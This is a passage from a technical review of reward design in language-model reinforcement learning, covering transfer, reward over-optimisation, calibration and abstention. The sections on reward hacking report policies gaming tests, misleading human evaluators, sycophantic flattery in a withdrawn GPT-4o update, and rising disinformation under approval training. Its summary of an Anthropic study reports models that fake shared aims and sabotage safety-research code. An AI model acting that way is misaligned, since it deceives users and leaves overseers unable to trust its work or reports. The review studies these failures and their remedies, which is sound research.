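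Bhaskar and colleagues compared their policies with policies from two other groups, one trained on a BLEU reward and the other on mathematics with checked answers. All of the policies started from Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | −65.8 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 35.4 | 4.9 |
| Open-ended requests, BLEU | 29.5 | −6.5 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model, direct answers | 48.4 | 13.4 |
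| Open-ended requests, reward model, with a plan | 54.0 | 22.2 |

The pattern is close to the one in the 4B Qwen model. Training on mathematics raises a pretrained model's score from almost zero to a middling level, and training on open-ended requests with a reward model raises it much further. The BLEU policy did no better than the mathematics policy on these two tests, although it trained on open-ended requests. On a third test, a newer version of Arena-Hard, it scored 12.8, slightly above the 10.8 of the policy that planned. A fixed program such as BLEU can therefore improve conversation, but BLEU falls well short of a reward model overall. The three groups used different training data and settings, so the table isolates the effect of the reward less cleanly than the 5,000-prompt experiment does.

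### Where the gains from checked answers disappear

Mathematics and programming resemble each other, so success in both may be a poor predictor of success in law or medicine. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 publicly available models, trained mostly on mathematics or code, with the same models before that training. The 16 benchmarks also covered law, finance, medicine and checking facts in tables. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points on tasks like those in their training and lost 3.19 on other tasks.

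Individual models varied widely around those averages. One programming model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other tasks, while eight of the 18 models got worse even on the kind of task they were trained on. The developers also used different data and methods, so the cause of any one change is uncertain.

The team therefore trained three policies of their own, using GRPO with checked answers and the same settings for each. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. One policy trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 questions that require knowledge of other subjects. The mathematics policy gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 on everything else combined. Its programming improved, so the loss came from the knowledge benchmarks, where the programming policy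 also got worse.

The oddest result came from the knowledge policy, which improved at mathematics but became worse on the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code follow common patterns of reasoning, whereas questions in law, finance and medicine have little in common with one another. They also describe loosely structured reasoning as a superset of structured reasoning, but one small policy is weak evidence for that claim.

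All of these benchmarks have right answers, and every reward in the controlled runs was a check, so the study does not cover conversation or reward models. It bears on the other half of the asymmetry, the claim that gains on checkable tasks spread easily. The results of Yin and colleagues hint at the same limit. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 4B model scored 43.4 per cent before training. After training with a verifier, it scored 43.4 when trained on Math and 38.9 when trained on Web questions. The policies trained with the reward model scored between 45.5 and 49.0. The benchmark has only 198 questions and scores fluctuated during training, so the difference between the rewards may be due to chance, but the scores do not show the large, uniform gain seen in programming.

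### Learning from one's own answers

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about transfer. They trained the same pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether its answers were correct. The other was trained to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks in each group.

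| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, checked answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical questions, and "other tasks" include conversation about a passage and following precise instructions. The paper prints the average of its four individual scores as 60.0, but the correct average is 51.0.

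Both methods improved the model's mathematics, but imitation made it much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Its IFEval score rose from 69.2 to 70.0 after reinforcement learning but fell to 42.3 after imitation. Huan and colleagues also examined how training changed word choice. In one reply, a resignation email, reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens and imitation changed the ranking of 158, including many, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", that belong in a mathematical argument.

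The average gains may overstate the positive transfer. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Most of the gain in other tasks comes from one conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Pretrained models often score as low as 10 because they don't answer in the expected form, and almost any kind of training can correct that. Imitation raised the planning score even further, to 68.6.

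The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the paper's earlier explanation and attributes transfer to *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from answers it has just written. It reports that this holds for both reinforcement learning and supervised learning. If so, the source of the answers may matter more than the kind of reward for preserving other skills.

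The experiment with 5,000 prompts fits this explanation. Every reinforcement learning run on the 4B model, with either reward, raised its MATH500 score from the initial 71.6. Training the model to imitate 5,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems lowered the score to 65.8, and training it to imitate 5,000 conversations lowered it to 46.2. Imitating conversations also lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests conversation, from 4.3 to 2.6.

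### Why the studies seem to disagree

The largest difference between the studies is the starting model. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues mostly began with pretrained models and found that training with checked answers produced broad gains. Hu and colleagues found narrow gains, but they began with a model that could already reason at length and present its answers properly. If much of the early gain consists of learning to answer in the right form and stop on time, a pretrained model will improve on almost every benchmark, while a model that already does both will improve on few.

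Two of the studies support this. Hu et al. and Yin et al. both trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with checked answers, and both found modest gains in mathematics and smaller ones elsewhere. In the first study, the model gained 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 on everything else. In the second, it gained 3.2 points on MATH500, 1.8 on HumanEval and about one on Arena-Hard.

The studies also disagree partly because they used different tests. In all three, training on mathematics improves programming. The losses in *Breaking Barriers* are in law, finance and medicine, which the other two studies hardly cover. The largest gains from reward models are in open-ended conversation, and neither Hu and colleagues nor Huan and colleagues had judges grade that.

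The claim that either reward teaches mathematics equally well may depend most on the length of the reasoning. In the study by Huan and colleagues, training with checked answers raised a 14B model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.0 to 55.7 per cent. Among the 4B policies, whose training answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, the largest rise on AIME was from 7.7 to 14.7 per cent. The 14B model's size and its much larger set of training problems could also explain the gap. But two rewards can look equivalent when they only bring out what a model can already do, and differ once it has to learn long solutions that it rarely gets right. None of these studies trained a reasoning model on the same hard problems once with a verifier and once with a reward model.

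## What models learn when a reward is optimised too hard

Most of the gains described so far come from training runs that stopped while the reward was still a fair guide to quality. If training continues, the policy can find answers that score well for reasons its developers never intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. With a reward model, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. With a verifier, the policy may pass the check without doing the task, or solve the task in a way that people struggle to follow.

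### The curve for a learned reward

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because people have to grade answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models, called the proxy, and used the gold model only to measure the results.

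They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

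The starting policy scores 0. The number $\alpha$ reflects the early gains, $\beta$ reflects the strength of the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the starting policy.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The true reward peaks at 1.48 when $d$ is 7.4, and the gain is gone when $d$ reaches 20.1. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.15, the true reward peaks at 3.0 when $d$ is 20.1. A small reduction in $\beta$ therefore lets training safely continue for much longer.

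The formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from a theory, and the one for reinforcement learning fails near the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size, so the main benefit of a larger reward model was a later and gentler decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A policy with six billion parameters started from a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same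 distance.

The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also explain why noise in the reward model can't by itself make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, both follow a bell curve, and the two vary equally. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, so the true reward still rises. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which its scores no longer track quality.

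The gold standard is itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

### Later work on the curve

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

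Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow and $M$ is the number of comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and picking it costs a divergence of about $\log n$, which explains the part with $K$. The other part follows from the data. In the model behind the formula, comparisons carry no information about an answer that appears in none of them, so the policy can only choose among the answers that do appear,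 of which there are at most $2M$.

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41 per cent. The permitted divergence should also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since slower growth wastes some of the data and faster growth risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. However, they optimised by best-of-N sampling and by reweighting the policy's answers according to reward, so the rule still needs testing in full reinforcement learning runs.

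Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model to the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that refitting $k$ times over a total distance $d$ adds $\beta d\log k$ to the true reward, if the same formula holds after every refit. They did not test this, and they expect the calculation to fail when the steps between refits are very short.

### Longer answers

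Length is the best-known quality that reward models overrate. Gao and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Longer answers may be better in the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better and applies this rule to answers far longer than any in that data. Or informative answers may tend to be long, in which case adding words without information raises the score without improving the answer. They mention that policies in other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

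*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting the score for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Presumably the policy shifted to other features that the training signal overrated. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more heavily on length.

Answers can also grow longer under other rewards. Policies trained on rubrics padded their answers with extra facts, and a policy rewarded only for correct arithmetic (described below) began solving each problem several times.

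### Wrong answers that people approve

The gold-standard experiments can't show whether a policy learns to fool people in addition to reward models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. In the second, a programming model of the same size wrote solutions to problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem.

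The team trained the reading policy with two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on votes by chatbot users. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This was similar to how people had judged programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

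Thirty-five evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to decide whether each reading answer was right, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and did not know which answers came from a trained policy. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

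| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after (%) | Wrong answers approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Approval rose because evaluators accepted more wrong answers, and in the first row they did worse than guessing. Evaluators were no less careful, since they used all the time allowed for reading and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained reading policy produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which its faulty programs often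 passed.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on whether the answer was correct. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and these policies misled evaluators far less often.

#### Faults in the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. During training, the software cut the reading passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could not favour true answers and could reward only persuasive arguments. The software also cut short about a third of the programming prompts, a less severe form of the same fault.

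Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. In a further run they cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

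Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The evaluators' mistakes were real, so the original experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more persuasive when neither the policy nor the reward model can distinguish true from false, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result also concerns a different kind of reward. Wen and colleagues chose the reward to imitate human judgement, but it depended on whether a program passed two easy tests, which is a checkable fact.

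### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is a clearer case of training on approval. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please, a behaviour usually called *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

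The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company says any of them may have contributed. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

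OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the model had been trained on.

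This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much user feedback contributed. The case does show that adding a reward can do harm by diluting another, even if the new reward is useful by itself.

### Training for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied approval as a reward under more controlled conditions. Their models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. An audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini read two versions and chose the one they preferred. The models then trained by imitating the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

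GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content before and after training. The table gives the percentage it flagged when the training method was text feedback.

| Content flagged | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
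| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. But in the paper's most striking result, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, the rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter, while the posts became slightly more popular.

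The abstract also mismatches some results. It sets a 6.3 per cent increase in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from plain imitation and the second from text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Correctly matched figures show the same pattern, so the error affects the apparent size of the trade-off between popularity and honesty more than the basic finding.

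Real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, so the gain in appeal to simulated customers carried over to humans in the one setting El and Zou checked. The training was light, with a single pass through the data, and it had the model imitate winning outputs instead of using reinforcement learning. The results do not show how much further the rates would move under stronger optimisation.

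### Passing a test without doing the task

Flattery doesn't affect a verifier's result, but a verifier tests only what its developer thought to test, so a faulty program can still pass. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) examines replies that obey every checkable instruction without doing what the user asked. It notes that earlier remedies added a learned preference model or had a language model check whether the reply met the user's intent, both of which add judgement to an objective reward.

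When a policy learns to exploit a check, it can appear to be improving on the training curve. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reproduced this pattern in a language model.

The habit can also spread beyond the tests where the policy learned it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models in an environment built to study such exploits, then gave them ordinary programming problems. On LeetCode problems, the worst model had cheated in 14 per cent of the programs that passed the visible tests, and two others in 10 per cent. Rates were higher on the easier HumanEval, perhaps because cheating successfully on a hard problem takes more skill. Not every model learned to exploit the reward.

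#### Effects on wider behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the damage can extend well beyond programming. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training whose tests they knew could be exploited. The model learned to exploit the tests, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious requests and sabotaging code for safety research.

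Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures were more effective: preventing the exploitation, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting these particular tests was acceptable. With the last measure, called *inoculation prompting*, the model still exploited the tests but no longer generalised from this to other misconduct. A likely explanation is that what a model learns from an exploit depends on whether it treats the exploit as a violation.

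The team deliberately chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about exploits in advance. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but provides little evidence of how often models learn to do so in ordinary training.

### Correct solutions that people cannot check

A check can have side effects even when the model doesn't exploit it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level arithmetic problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Accuracy rose strongly, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

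The team showed solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably. They were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions, especially for problems the model often got wrong, where a human check is most useful.

Kirchner and colleagues then added a reward for being easy to check. A much smaller model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The main model, the *prover*, alternated between a helpful role and a sneaky role. It earned reward for convincing the small model, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The small model then trained on solutions from both roles and became harder to fool, and the cycle repeated.

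After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a *legibility tax*. They suggest that a model could avoid it by reasoning in whatever form works best and then writing a separate explanation for the reader.

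Legibility is not always lost. When Wen and colleagues trained their programming policy on the full set of tests, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. On the reading task, training on correctness left the explanations unconvincing, and evaluators more often said they were unsure. The reward did not measure the explanation in either case, so its quality could improve or worsen.

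### Whether checks are harder to exploit

Developers often say that a check is harder to exploit than a learned score. The best argument for this is that a perfect check's reward always matches correctness, however far the policy moves from its starting point. Further optimisation therefore doesn't cause the later decline that Gao and colleagues measured, at least in correctness. A formal proof checker comes close to this ideal if the theorem is stated correctly.

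The claim is less secure for other checks, partly because it doesn't separate what a score represents from what computes it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compared programs and trained models that judged whether a mathematical answer was correct. The programs rejected many right answers. The trained models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit when used as a reward in training, even though they were judging a matter of fact. Trained models that output only a verdict were much harder to exploit than those that wrote out their reasoning first.

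A reward computed by a fixed program can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues cite an early summarisation model that was trained on ROUGE, a formula for the overlap between a summary and a reference text, and wrote barely readable summaries. Their own programming reward, also a fixed program, failed because passing two easy tests is poor evidence that a program is correct.

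Measurements from 2026 help show which flaws matter. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak programming tests did not increase the share of wrong programs among those that passed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) summarises this result by saying that the starting model already wrote those wrong programs. By contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues found that false credit grew when they trained on rubrics with a weak judge, but not with a strong one. The two studies used different tasks and counted different things, so their apparent support for the common claim is uncertain.

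*Wrong the Same Way* offers a more general explanation. The policy uses the same network for every prompt, so what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. Suppose the policy passes the check on 40 per cent of its attempts overall, and sometimes gives a stock answer that is always wrong. In a simplified version of the paper's rule, that answer becomes more common if the check accepts it on half of the prompts, because it earns more than average, and rarer if the check accepts it on only a tenth, because it earns less. When the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each prompt, the effect disappeared.

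The dangerous errors in a reward, whatever its source, are therefore those a policy can exploit on almost every prompt. Examples are a reward model's bias toward long answers and a flaw in the software that runs all the tests. The rule also implies that hard tasks carry more risk, because a policy that seldom solves them correctly has a low average score, which a wrong answer can more easily exceed.

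It also matters whether a verifier gives too much credit or too little. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) started from tasks with an exact reward and built seven verifiers, each with a fault at one stage of the scoring. As the title indicates, the reward hacking came from verifiers that give too much credit. A verifier that rejects correct answers slows learning but gives the policy less to exploit.

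None of these studies compared how the same policy exploits a check and a reward model on the same task. Yin and colleagues came closest, training on the same mathematics problems with each reward and reaching almost the same test scores. Their runs were short, so the result shows only that the policy did not visibly exploit the reward model under light training.

Developers can look for exploitation directly by checking a sample of rewarded answers more carefully than the reward does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* used such audits to correct the training updates, and correctness rose again. Auditors must be able to recognise wrong answers that the verifier accepted, which is harder when training has also made the answers more persuasive or less readable.

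## Confidence and variety of answers

Accuracy and win rates score answers one at a time, without measuring whether the model indicates that an answer may be wrong or how much its answers vary when people repeat a question. Training can make either of these worse while accuracy or win rate rises.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 70 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. Researchers measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to its answer or by a figure it states in words, and the two can differ.

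### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Suppose someone asks for a little-known person's date of birth, and the policy's best guess is right with probability $p$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even at one chance in 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for all grading of this kind.

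When a right answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, GRPO gives "I don't know" the same advantage as a confident falsehood. If two of eight answers are right, that advantage is −0.58. Yin and colleagues' verifier can penalize "I don't know" even more, since it scores a response with no final answer below a wrong one.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, guessing pays only when

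$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, the policy should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent confident. A threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, which is 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. The penalty of 2 that Kalai and colleagues give for 75 per cent corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. They recommend stating the threshold in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

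Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing only if abstaining scores better than being wrong. *DAPO* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $2p-1$ on average, which is at least as good as the −1 for abstaining. After GRPO's rescaling, this reward is identical to giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

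Suppose that abstaining earns 0, and that a group has two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions. Their advantages are +1.44, −1.12 and +0.16, so training makes abstaining slightly more common. But a policy that always abstains on hard questions no longer produces the occasional right answer it could learn from.

### Where the guesses come from

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to pretraining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. A model can't work out a birthday from patterns in its training text, so the text has to include the date. Under the assumptions of their theory, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at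 least roughly 20 per cent of them wrong.

Fine-tuning could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower on its grading scale than a fair answer containing a falsehood. A developer who wants to rank high on leaderboards therefore has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

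The proof about grading is sound, but the argument about developers rests on incentives and a count of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained with a penalty to one trained without it.

### A reward for truthful confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose a different remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards: Training LMs to Reason About Their Uncertainty*. (The 2026 study of forgetting by Zaradoukas and colleagues has the same main title but is unrelated.) The policy gives an answer and then states its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1. With $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

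$$r=a-(q-a)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of error in weather forecasts and other predictions. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

To find the best confidence to state, suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. The average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

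The last term is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the policy does best by stating the true probability, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating that probability gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. If the chance is 30 per cent, the average rewards are 0.09 and −0.40.

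Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a policy could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, a risk that Damani and colleagues see in earlier methods. Some other measures of calibration fail even when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, gives a penalty of $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, given with 50 per cent confidence, then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

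This reward teaches a policy to label its guesses as guesses. It does not teach the policy to withhold them, because $p^2$ is positive even for an answer that is unlikely to be correct. The developer can then set the minimum confidence an answer needs before users see it.

### Results of the calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, which covered subjects including mathematics, science and trivia.

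The table shows accuracy and *expected calibration error*. To compute this error, the researchers sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets (%) | Calibration error on other sets |
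|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward gave nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary reward and far better calibration. It also did slightly better than adding a second model, which requires more computation during both training and use.

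The abstract states that ordinary training hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. It fell because accuracy rose, not because the policy became better at judging its own answers. The error equals the share of answers the policy got wrong, which is what a model would score if it always reported 100 per cent confidence. The policy's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error increased. The researchers asked this policy for its confidence only during testing, so training had not taught it how to reply.

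Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.7 per cent with the calibration reward and 72.9 per cent with the ordinary one, and the calibration errors were 0.10 and 0.26 respectively. On other subjects the calibration reward cut the error from 0.49 to 0.25, though accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

Most of the improvement came from the calibration reward itself rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the policy trained with it wrote before stating its confidence. When the team told this policy to skip the analysis, its HotpotQA error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary policy to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

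An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On those questions, the policy sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. The evidence also comes from a single model with seven billion parameters and from questions with short, checkable answers. The method requires a way to check whether an answer is right, so it does not extend directly to advice or essays.

### Confidence after preference training

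The score a reward model gives "I don't know" depends on how labellers judged such replies. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A policy can then raise its reward by sounding sure, much as it can by flattering the user. But labellers can also mark down falsehoods they notice, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and DPO reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions.

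Preference training can also make a model's answer probabilities less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also reports that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF may undo this.

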